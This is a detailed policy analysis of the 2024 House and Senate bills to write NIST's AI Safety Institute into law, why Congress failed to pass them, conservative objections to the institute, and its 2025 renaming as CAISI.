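The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9497 two days after its introduction, at a meeting where it passed nine AI bills. It approved H.R. 9497 with amendments by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

In the bill as introduced, the sentence that opens the list of the center's activities was ungrammatical, and two later provisions referred to that list by the wrong paragraph number. Such errors are typical of a bill rearranged late in drafting, and a committee can correct them without any disagreement over policy.

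The bill had broad support outside Congress. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cohere, along with Carnegie Mellon University and two groups that advocate AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. Scale AI, which became the institute's testing partner five months later, also endorsed the bill.

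### The two bills compared

The House column shows the bill as introduced. The two Senate columns show how much S. 4178 changed between the April version and the one Cantwell formally reported to the Senate in December.

| | S. 4178, April 2024 | S. 4178, committee's version | H.R. 9497, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
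| Place in law | Separate section | NIST's founding law, new section 22B | National AI Initiative Act of 2020, new section 5304 |
| Deadline to establish it | One year | 90 days | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Head | Its own director | Not specified | NIST's director or a designee |
| Testing of models | Regular evaluations, plus a voluntary program run through the institute | Assessments by the institute, plus a voluntary program run by NIST and the Energy Department | Evaluations allowed but not required |
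| Money authorized for it | No stated sum | No stated sum | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Companies' information | Voluntary | Voluntary; only the company and the institute may see confidential material | Voluntary; no agency may use it to regulate the company |
| New enforcement power | None | None | None |
| Expiry | None | None for the institute; seven years for the testing program | Six years |

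Both bills would also have required a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups to support the center, and would have extended NIST's special authority to hire technical experts outside the normal federal process. The Senate bill would have raised the number of such experts from 15 to 30 and kept the authority until the end of 2035. The House bill would have extended it from 2027 to 2029, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate summarized in LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

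### Why did the House leave "safety" out of the name?

Obernolte and his cosponsors do not appear to have explained the choice publicly. They clearly weren't trying to keep the center from working on safety, since the word appears more than a dozen times in the section that would have established it. Most of the center's purposes included the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, and NIST would have had to support research on "demonstrable safety risks".

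The House bill probably used "reliability" instead of "safety" for political reasons. Harris had announced the AI Safety Institute herself, and by September 2024 she was the Democratic candidate for president. The Republican platform adopted in July promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and at the Senate markup Cruz had attacked what he called "a radical AI Safety Institute". Republicans controlled the House, so a bill that supported much the same work under another name would have been easier to pass. The choice may also have had a technical reason, since "reliability" is a familiar term in measurement and engineering and covers failures that nobody would call a safety problem.

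The Senate committee's text kept the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", but "safety" appears nowhere else in section 22B. Under the April version of the bill, the institute would research "system and model safety" and develop guidelines for "safe" development. The committee's version refers to "reliable and secure" development instead. It also shortened the definition of red-teaming, which had mentioned harmful outputs and misuse, to "structured adversarial testing efforts".

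The House bill was more explicit about safety in the functions it listed, although only the Senate bill put "safety" in the name of its proposed body. The Senate sponsors later dropped that name in S. 3952, the 2026 version before Congress, which has a "Center" in place of the institute.

### What the chambers would have had to reconcile

Some of the differences between the House and Senate texts look easy to settle. The Senate could have accepted $10 million, which was a small sum and only an authorization. The chambers could also have agreed on an expiry date or on which law to amend without much changing the center's work.

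Agreeing on the name would have been harder, because the negotiations would have taken place just before or just after a presidential election. Negotiators would also have had to decide whether the center would be required to test models or only allowed to. They could have combined the two bills' approaches to companies' information, but then the center could not have shown confidential findings to other agencies or let them act on what they learned. A better compromise would probably have let the center share urgent findings with national security agencies while keeping the House's limit on regulation.

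The bills differed most in scope. H.R. 9497 dealt almost entirely with the center. S. 4178 also covered international alliances on standards (which China could not join until it complied with its World Trade Organization commitments), public data for training AI, prize competitions and the new foundation. It also included Cruz's directive on race, sex and equity in federal AI policy. The House bill had no such directive, and the subject was far more divisive than the details of a testing office. House and Senate negotiators could have left the directive out, but that would have removed the only concession Cruz is known to have won on the bill.

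The Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 in July, and Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) reported that the Senate was expected to be able to take it up from September. Cantwell formally reported the bill on 18 December, 20 weeks after the vote and with 16 days left in the two-year Congress. LegiList shows that she did so without the written report that committees often use to explain a bill. The Congressional Budget Office sent its estimate for the House bill also on 18 December.

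## Why did Congress not pass a bill at the end of 2024?

The best-documented reason is opposition from Senator Ted Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans, who kept the institute's bill out of the large bills that Congress had to pass before year's end. The November election strengthened their position, because Republicans won control of the Senate and could wait until January. The House and Senate texts also differed, and floor time was short, but there is much less evidence that either problem decided the outcome.

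### The October letter

On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the election, a coalition wrote to the Democratic and Republican leaders of both chambers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had endorsed the House bill, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, organized the letter and were among its 66 signatories. They had organized a similar letter to committee leaders, with more than 45 signatories, on 29 July, two days before the Senate markup (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*).

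The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with chipmakers such as Intel and AMD. Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the National Retail Federation also signed, as did several groups that campaign on the dangers of AI, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice.

In the letter, ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to pass a law authorizing the institute before the end of the session. They praised both committees' bills without choosing between them, and told the leaders that the chambers now had to agree on a final text. They wanted that text to "codify and provide the resources for" an institute focused on research and on testing AI systems before release. Neither committee's bill guaranteed this much, since neither required regular testing of companies' models. They gave no figure for the resources.

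The companies' stated reasons were international influence and certainty. Other countries were setting up their own AI safety institutes, and the signatories warned that the United States might end up "letting other countries write the rules". According to *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ITI president Jason Oxman said that permanent authorization would provide certainty about the institute's role in AI innovation and adoption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "the single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass that year.

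The companies probably had another reason to support the institute, which the letter doesn't mention. They risked little because the institute could not stop them from releasing anything, and a credible voluntary tester might weaken the case for a compulsory one. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a practical interest in preserving the office that had agreed to test their models.

Later in October, President Biden expanded the institute's role through a national security memorandum that made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the institute still had limited resources and no formal authorization. The memorandum could not fix either problem, and the next president could withdraw it.

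### Lobbying after the election

Donald Trump won the presidency on 5 November, and Republicans took the Senate and kept the House. Supporters of the institute had to persuade a party whose platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

The advocacy group Encode congratulated Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, in its list of priorities for the lame-duck session. It presented the institute's bill as one of several measures that would help the new administration get started, and emphasized that the institute had no authority to restrict the development or release of AI models. The list included five other measures, so even the bill's supporters were asking Congress to spend time on other legislation.

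On 21 November, 11 groups sent the same four leaders another letter, published by the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024). Only four of the 11 had signed the October letter, and none was an AI developer. They asked for the two bills on the institute, the CREATE AI Act on computing resources for researchers, and two bills on how federal agencies use AI.

The groups' tone had also changed, from an October letter mostly about American leadership and competitiveness to a November letter warning of terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents". Those warnings may have been less persuasive to the Republicans whose votes the groups now needed. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher at George Mason University, wrote in November that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" (Basu 2024, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers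 Braces for Trump*).

Members of both parties were optimistic about the bill's chances, Republicans most of all, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more doubtful. He told Roll Call, in *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), that lawmakers might "hit pause" until the next session, given Republican concerns that the institute's remit was too broad.

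### How the text missed the defense bill

The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 was the supporters' best chance. Leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees were negotiating a compromise between the chambers' versions, which both chambers would then vote on. Sponsors of unrelated measures had to get them into the compromise before the negotiators published it.

Adding a measure to the annual defense bill required agreement from several people. In September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, had filed a package of 93 amendments for the negotiations. All of them had support from both parties, the Senate's leaders and the committees responsible for their subjects, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). A year later, while opposing a different AI measure, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers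 said negotiators customarily add such measures when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

The four corners are the chair and ranking member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For the institute, they were Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren in the House, and Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz in the Senate. All except Cruz had sponsored one of the two bills. Under the custom Rogers described, Cruz's opposition alone could have kept the institute out.

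Wicker's position makes this explanation more convincing. He was one of the NDAA's main negotiators and also a sponsor of S. 4178, so the bill probably did not fail for lack of interest among the Senate's defense negotiators.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were discussing a wider package of AI bills. On 12 November, a House Republican leadership aide said the chambers were still negotiating over which AI measures to put in the NDAA, according to Axios (2024). The leading candidates included the bills that the House Science Committee had approved in September. H.R. 9497 was one of those bills, although Axios gave the CREATE AI Act as its example.

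Negotiators published their compromise NDAA on 7 December. The package Johnson and Schumer had discussed "didn't materialize", according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). *Yippee Ki-Yay, NDAA* (2024), a newsletter from the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group, confirmed that the text did not codify the institute. The bill also omitted the CREATE AI Act. It did establish an AI Security Center, but inside the National Security Agency.

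The text on the institute may never have been in a draft of the compromise. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) describes the bill as one that lawmakers "had hoped to include in must-pass legislation but could not". These accounts don't identify who made the final decision or at which meeting.

The House passed the NDAA on 11 December and the Senate passed it on 18 December, by 85 votes to 14, according to National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described the bill's AI provisions as the first that Congress had passed in that two-year term, and probably the last. They mostly concerned the military's own use of AI.

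### The December spending bill

The one large bill remaining was a stopgap spending bill, which Congress had to pass by the end of 20 December to avoid a government shutdown. House leaders released a 1,547-page text on 17 December. It included several technology measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes and restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. The institute was not among the measures that Axios (2024) listed.

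Elon Musk attacked the bill in dozens of posts on X. Trump and Vance then called for a "streamlined" version, and Johnson withdrew the bill. House Republicans left the technology measures out of their second version (Axios, *Tech measures are not in the new CR*, 2024).

Axios reported on 12 December that senators' objections had kept the institute out of must-pass legislation. The spending bill did not appear until five days later, so Musk's campaign against it does not explain why Congress failed to write the institute into law. At most, the bill's collapse removed a last slim chance.

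### How strong is the case against Cruz?

On 12 December, Axios attributed the exclusion of several AI measures, including the institute's bill, to "a few Senate Republican hold-outs, including Cruz". Cruz told Axios he saw such bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. The following February, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that Cruz "killed the bill last year".

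Schumer gave a similar account in a Senate speech on 10 December, without naming Cruz. According to the Congressional Record, he said he and Johnson had agreed to have the committees look for a way to pass AI legislation before the end of the year. He said Senate Republicans walked away after the election, and he urged his colleagues not to let a "handful" of them stop further work. He thanked two Republicans, Young and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, for their help.

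The two reports that name Cruz come from one outlet, and Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party. None of the three accounts explains exactly how the objectors blocked the bill. But they are consistent with one another and with Cruz's attempt in July to remove the institute from S. 4178 in committee.

Cruz's likely methods are easier to infer. As the Commerce Committee's ranking member, he could refuse the agreement that the NDAA's negotiators looked for. Like any senator, he could also object if Schumer tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, the Senate's usual shortcut for bills without serious opposition. Overcoming an objection would have taken Schumer days of floor time. Cruz was also about to become the committee's chair, so other senators with bills before it had reason to stay on good terms with him.

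Young seemed frustrated and told Axios that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy. That claim seems to contradict Cruz's public attacks on it, but Young may have meant that Cruz was objecting to Biden's AI policy rather than to what the bill would do. Young offered to rename the institute and edit the bill to meet anyone's concerns.

### What difference did the election make?

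Cruz opposed the institute months before the election, but the result made his objection harder to overcome. Axios pointed out on 12 November that Republicans had little incentive to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they had control. Roll Call published a similar prediction by Castro. Both appeared before the negotiations failed, which makes them better evidence than the explanation Schumer gave afterwards.

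NOTUS found optimism among Republicans, which suggests that most of the party hadn't turned against the institute. Rounds was still praising NIST's work in December, and Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, told Basu that there was relative consensus in the Senate that the agency's role was important. These reports are more consistent with a small number of determined opponents than with a general loss of Republican support.

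Trump's pledge to repeal Biden's AI order had a less certain effect. It gave supporters a reason to hurry, because many people mistakenly believed that the institute depended on the order. Transformer made this mistake and corrected it on 8 November. The pledge may also have made some Republicans reluctant to make permanent an office they associated with Biden. That is a reasonable inference from Cruz's stated objection, but the news reports don't name a senator who opposed the bill because of the pledge.

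### Differences between the chambers, and the shortage of time

The House and Senate bills differed in ways that negotiators would have had to settle, but reports on the bill's failure don't attribute it to these differences. Axios did report such a problem with a quantum research bill, because the Senate Commerce Committee had produced no text that negotiators could reconcile with the House's. If a similar problem had stopped the institute's bill, reporters covering both bills would probably have noticed. Negotiators also tend to settle such differences only after their leaders decide they want a law.

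A shortage of time is a better supported explanation. Congress had 24 legislative days left on 12 November, and Senate Democrats' main priority was to confirm Biden's judicial nominees. Schumer also announced votes on two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board in the same speech in which he complained about the AI talks. As majority leader, he could have tried to bring up S. 4178 by itself, but he evidently gave other business priority.

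Lack of time can't fully explain the failure, because a measure inside the NDAA needs almost no floor time of its own. The late paperwork on the two bills is a weak explanation for the same reason. The shortage of time mattered mainly because it left the sponsors dependent on larger bills, where a few opponents had more power.

Johnson also had the power to keep the institute out of the NDAA. He refused Schumer's request to add the Antisemitism Awareness Act to the same bill, arguing that the Act might be outside the bill's scope and that Schumer should hold a separate Senate vote, according to Jewish Insider (2024). He could have made the same argument about a civilian AI office, but there is no sign that he did, and Schumer described their talks on AI as productive.

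### The House task force report

The House had also set up a bipartisan task force on AI, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. Its final report, published in December 2024, contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026). The task force recommended advancing AI evaluations, expanding researchers' access to computing power and investing in AI education in schools. It also emphasized the role of NIST and other research agencies in setting standards.

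These recommendations supported the kind of work the institute did but did not endorse the House bill. A person familiar with the report told Axios that it mentioned no bills, but Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, said that it mentioned the CREATE AI Act throughout.

Members were still reading the report in the week of 9 December, and Axios expected its release the week after. The NDAA's negotiators had published their text on 7 December, before the report could influence them. An earlier release might not have helped much, because Obernolte and Lieu already sponsored H.R. 9497 and the opposition was in the Senate.

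Both 2024 bills expired when the new Congress began on 3 January 2025. Obernolte told a House hearing in February that "we're going to try again this year" (Baksh 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). Young was more cautious and held his bill back until he knew what the Trump administration planned to do with the institute. Obernolte's 2026 plan to codify the center built on the task force's recommendations, according to MeriTalk.

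## What did conservative critics object to, and how did supporters answer?

Conservatives who opposed the AI Safety Institute mostly feared that, although it had no power over AI companies, its voluntary standards would become binding rules that restricted speech, favored large companies and followed European practice. Some also thought the private sector could do the testing itself. Supporters, many of them also conservatives, answered that the institute could only advise, and that the government needed its own knowledge of what powerful models could do. By 2026 House Republicans broadly accepted the institute's successor, CAISI, but the fear that it would gradually lead to regulation had persisted beyond the Biden administration.

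### Would voluntary standards turn into rules?

At the Senate markup in July 2024, Ted Cruz argued that S. 4178 would let the institute make NIST's risk management framework "the standard for regulating AI". He predicted, according to a recording published by Forbes, that developers would have to assess their systems' environmental impact and submit to audits, though the bill required neither.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made a more careful version of the argument on the day Biden signed his AI order. In *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he did not object to agencies using NIST's framework, which he called voluntary and flexible, but he worried that they would gradually convert it into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". Government purchasing was one way to do this, because federal agencies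 buy so much technology that the conditions they set can influence how companies build AI. The institute's *Welcome to the Techlash* applied Thierer's argument to S. 4178, on the grounds that the bill would codify what the Biden administration was already doing.

Maria Cantwell replied at the markup that the bill did "not include any new requirement on companies". She also said that standards government and industry had developed together helped the internet economy grow. Her reply was accurate, but it didn't address Thierer's worry about what other agencies would do with NIST's guidance.

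NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a useful test of his argument. Liu (2026) traces its history in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. NIST published the framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private companies, and a law passed that year kept it voluntary. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework, and agencies that did badly risked their technology budgets. Procurement rules required government contractors to follow it. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, gave companies a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs were in line with such standards.

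Liu wants AI guidance to follow a similar path, so the critics aren't exaggerating. The history supports Thierer's account of how guidance becomes less voluntary over time. It gives less support to Cruz's prediction of compulsory audits, because after twelve years the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

It also suggests that blocking the institute's bill would have done little to prevent the problem. Other parts of the government made the framework binding on agencies, and section 22A requires NIST to write AI guidelines whether or not the center exists. A critic with Thierer's concerns might have done better to seek limits on how agencies use NIST's guidance. The 2024 House bill restricted how agencies could use companies' information, but not how they could use guidelines.

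### Safety and political speech

Cruz set out his fears about speech most fully in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He argued that people who warned about AI's "risks" often meant disinformation and bias, and that standards against those risks would let unelected officials "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material".

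Cruz's best evidence was NIST's generative AI companion to its risk management framework, which aims to help developers reduce "mis- and disinformation or hate speech". He said another federal agency had used the same concerns to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic. The argument doesn't depend on a formal ban, because a developer that wanted good relations with the government could train its model to avoid certain answers, and users would never know what it might otherwise have told them.

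Howard Lutnick used similar language when he renamed the institute in June 2025. He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to the Department of Commerce. His statement gave no example of the institute censoring anything.

The best reply is that the institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published two days before Cruz's letter, did not cover disinformation or bias. Biden had ordered NIST to write the document Cruz quoted, and NIST could have written it without the institute.

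Republicans later tried to address the guidance directly. At a House hearing in January 2026, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican and chair of the House Science Committee, asked about the administration's plan to revise NIST's framework. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said he wanted to "depoliticize NIST as much as possible" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

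But the Trump administration is also interested in the politics of AI models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations where appropriate. It also recommended that the government buy advanced language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". Publishing an evaluation of a Chinese model informs users without restricting the model. The purchasing rule is closer to what Cruz feared, because officials must decide which answers are biased, and an American company could lose business over their decision. Anyone who objected in principle to Biden's officials influencing what models say has reason to object to the purchasing rule too.

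### Large companies and their smaller rivals

Cruz also accused the AI industry of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. At the markup, he said wealthy AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud when lawmakers create a new bureaucracy. He said the rules then protect those companies from competition. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill, which gave his argument some support.

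Smaller companies have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for paperwork. Thierer told the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025 that "Little Tech" innovators struggle with confusing and costly compliance requirements. Open-weight developers could also hardly comply with a guideline that expected them to monitor their users or withdraw a dangerous model, because anyone can keep a copy of what they release.

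Cantwell pointed to the variety of the institute's supporters, who included both the defense contractor Palantir and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. This range of support showed that large AI companies weren't the institute's only backers, but it didn't show how the institute's standards would affect small companies. A better answer is that a small company can ignore a voluntary guideline, and would suffer mainly if agencies made the guideline compulsory or large customers began to insist on it.

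Federal policy has also moved in favor of open-weight models. Trump's action plan encourages them, partly because startups can use them without depending on one provider. Even the Great American AI Act would impose duties only on AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The objection that access to the center is unequal is harder to dismiss. The five developers with testing agreements are all large companies, and they can learn about flaws from government specialists and get to know the officials involved. This is partly unavoidable, since few small companies build frontier models, but publishing the center's methods and results would narrow the gap. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in a June 2026 letter to two White House officials. Budd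 (2026) wrote that open findings benefit future researchers and "the entire research ecosystem".

### Would cooperation import foreign rules?

Cruz's letter to Garland was mainly about foreign influence. The UK institute was holding a conference in San Francisco that week with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal.

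Cruz pointed out that GovAI's leaders were based in Britain and that it had research collaborations with the UK institute. GovAI's staff had commented on American AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers. The group also belonged to the US institute's consortium, and NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. Cruz asked the Justice Department for its records on GovAI by 12 December. Reuters reported that GovAI acknowledged it knew of his request.

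The letter showed that GovAI was British and tried to influence American policy, but not that it was acting for the British government. Under the definition Cruz quoted, a foreign principal must direct, control or largely finance the organization's activities, or the organization must act at its request. He cited no instructions from British officials and gave no funding figures. He also called the UK institute a "regulator", although the mission he quoted was to understand the risks of advanced AI and "enable its governance".

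Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Commerce Department had signed a memorandum with Britain on AI testing in April 2024, and Cruz said that Congress still hadn't received a copy seven months later. At the July markup, he had proposed an amendment that he described as a requirement to notify Congress of such agreements. But the text he read aloud would have required both chambers to approve any agreement with a foreign government on overseeing or regulating private-sector AI before it could take effect.

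Cantwell objected that the amendment would hold up ordinary cooperation, such as research with Japan on testing composite materials. Her example probably fell outside the amendment, which covered only AI oversight and regulation. The committee rejected it 15–11, with Todd Young voting against Cruz. Simply requiring that Congress be sent a copy of each agreement would have dealt with the secrecy with much less delay.

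Cantwell replied more broadly that the United States should persuade other democracies to adopt its ideas, an approach she called a "technology NATO". Lutnick later brought the center's international work closer to Cruz's aims by instructing it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This weakens the argument that the center is a channel for European rules, since it is now supposed to resist them.

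In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. His office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* describes state-backed propaganda, foreign-linked nonprofits and obscure funding. Gooden was most concerned about "foreign adversaries", whereas Cruz had criticized the governments of American allies.

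### Did the government need its own tester?

Kratsios said in July 2025 that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He wanted NIST to return to measurement science and define what makes a good evaluation. Industry could then agree on the standards and run the evaluations itself, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

Thierer pointed out in 2023 that AI developers regularly attacked their own models to find flaws. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, he urged Congress to rely on existing federal agencies before "adding another federal bureaucracy", but he praised NIST's work with developers on voluntary standards.

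Jay Obernolte answered the charge of duplication at the January 2026 hearing. He said the center's evaluations help create a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries, so that each doesn't have to "reinvent the wheel". A medical regulator and a banking regulator could use the same methods instead of each developing its own.

With this answer, Obernolte partly concedes Thierer's argument about back-door regulation, since he expects regulators to use the center's work. But both men want existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, and in his testimony Thierer approvingly cited Obernolte's view that policy should focus on outcomes.

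The case for government testing is strongest where a model might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the federal government should have a robust capacity to test for catastrophic misuse. Developers have an interest in favorable results, and they may not have the government's classified knowledge of weapons. Even a well-funded developer can miss flaws. The center's staff found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed.

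Overlap with NIST's own laboratories is a more plausible problem, but it mostly concerns standards. Lutnick told the center to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to help industry develop standards. If the center gave up testing to concentrate on that work, as Kratsios seemed to prefer, it would overlap more with the laboratory.

Kratsios had softened by January 2026, when he called the center "a very important part of the larger AI agenda". Obernolte asked him whether Congress should write it into law, but Kratsios said only that the center should focus on standards and did not answer the question.

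### The conservative case for the center

Conservative supporters now talk mostly about China. Obernolte commended the center's report on DeepSeek. Budd wrote that the center had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones, and that its research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He argued that the center helped American companies compete, whereas Cruz had warned in 2024 that the institute would help China by slowing them down.

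If Republicans value the center for showing that American models are better, its staff may find it harder to publish a result that favors a Chinese one. Foreign buyers would also have less reason to trust its comparisons.

Some conservatives also see the center as part of a federal alternative to state AI laws. Thierer asked Congress in 2024 to override the "confusing patchwork" of state and local rules. In January 2026, Gardner, Chilson and colleagues (2026) signed a coalition letter supporting temporary federal preemption. The coalition included Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute. Kratsios supported the same policy at the House hearing, saying that companies with "deep pockets" cope best with 50 sets of rules, while startups struggle.

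Congress could preempt state laws without a testing center, but preemption is easier to defend if Congress puts something in their place. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their citizens while passing nothing itself. The Great American AI Act would codify the center and, for three years, bar states from regulating the development of AI models.

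This combination also reduces support for the center. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two labor unions gave the draft a "hard no". Because of preemption, a conservative who likes the center could still vote against a bill codifying it.

### How far had positions moved by 2026?

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Sixteen months later, the Republican-led House Science Committee voted unanimously to codify CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI's funding should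 perhaps be higher than his colleagues were proposing.

The shift was smaller than the contrast makes it look. The same committee had approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote in 2024 under another Republican chair, Frank Lucas. In the Senate that year, Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker sponsored the bill to write the institute into law and also voted for Cruz's failed amendment to rescind Biden's AI order. They evidently thought they could oppose Biden's AI policy and still support a government testing office.

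Budd's position is harder to classify. He voted for several of Cruz's amendments in 2024, and by June 2026 he was asking the White House to let the center keep publishing its research. But the committee had adopted three of his amendments to the institute's bill, so he may never have opposed the institute itself.

The bill's sponsors also adapted to the new administration. In 2024 Senator Todd Young said he wanted AI to reflect "our democratic values", as MeriTalk reported. When he and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026, he said "American values" instead. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, described the new version as reflecting Trump's action plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding".

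Republicans may also be more comfortable with the center because a Republican president now controls it. If so, some of their support could disappear under a Democratic one. Cruz's position matters more than the House committee's unanimity because he chairs the Senate committee that would have to take up Young's bill. His AI framework, published in September 2025, includes protecting free speech and preventing a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", according to the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*.

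The critics' most lasting fear is that voluntary cooperation will become compulsory. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The order gave the National Security Agency the lead in setting the threshold for which models it covered. It also included a disclaimer that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, which Lawfare interpreted as an answer to critics who might call the process a back door to such licensing.

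Free-market groups welcomed the disclaimer but weren't fully reassured. In RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026), David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued that a company dependent on government contracts might be unable to refuse. He thought the administration's treatment of Anthropic had already shown that it was willing to punish companies that resisted. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews warned that the government's choice of "trusted partners" could favor selected firms and turn cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance".

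These critics made much the same argument against a Republican president that Thierer had made against Biden, which suggests that the objection was never just partisan. The disclaimer can't fully resolve their concern, because a company that fears losing government business may comply even when the law doesn't require it.

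## What did the 2025 renaming change?

The June 2025 renaming changed the center's stated purpose more than its daily work. In a single press statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety", left out some broader social aims, and gave the center new work on foreign models, which has mostly meant Chinese ones. Its staff kept testing American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements.

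### January to May 2025

The institute's future looked doubtful in the weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she wrote on LinkedIn that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright". Senior officials often leave when a new administration takes office, so her departure was weak evidence of a plan to close the institute.

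The following week, Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris without any of the institute's technical staff. Anonymous sources in Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff* said the administration had canceled the staff's trips, but cautioned that this was probably because the Commerce Department was still in transition. The administration had also canceled trips by Homeland Security officials, which makes a deliberate snub to the institute less likely.

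The threat of job cuts was more serious. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure but noted that officials hadn't settled the final number. On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in offices handling semiconductor programs, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute's testers therefore seem to have kept their jobs in that round.

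NIST also reportedly removed references to safety and fairness from the agreement that members of the institute's research consortium sign, though the evidence for this is weaker. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote in April that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. This account is consistent with the reported change but doesn't confirm the agreement's wording.

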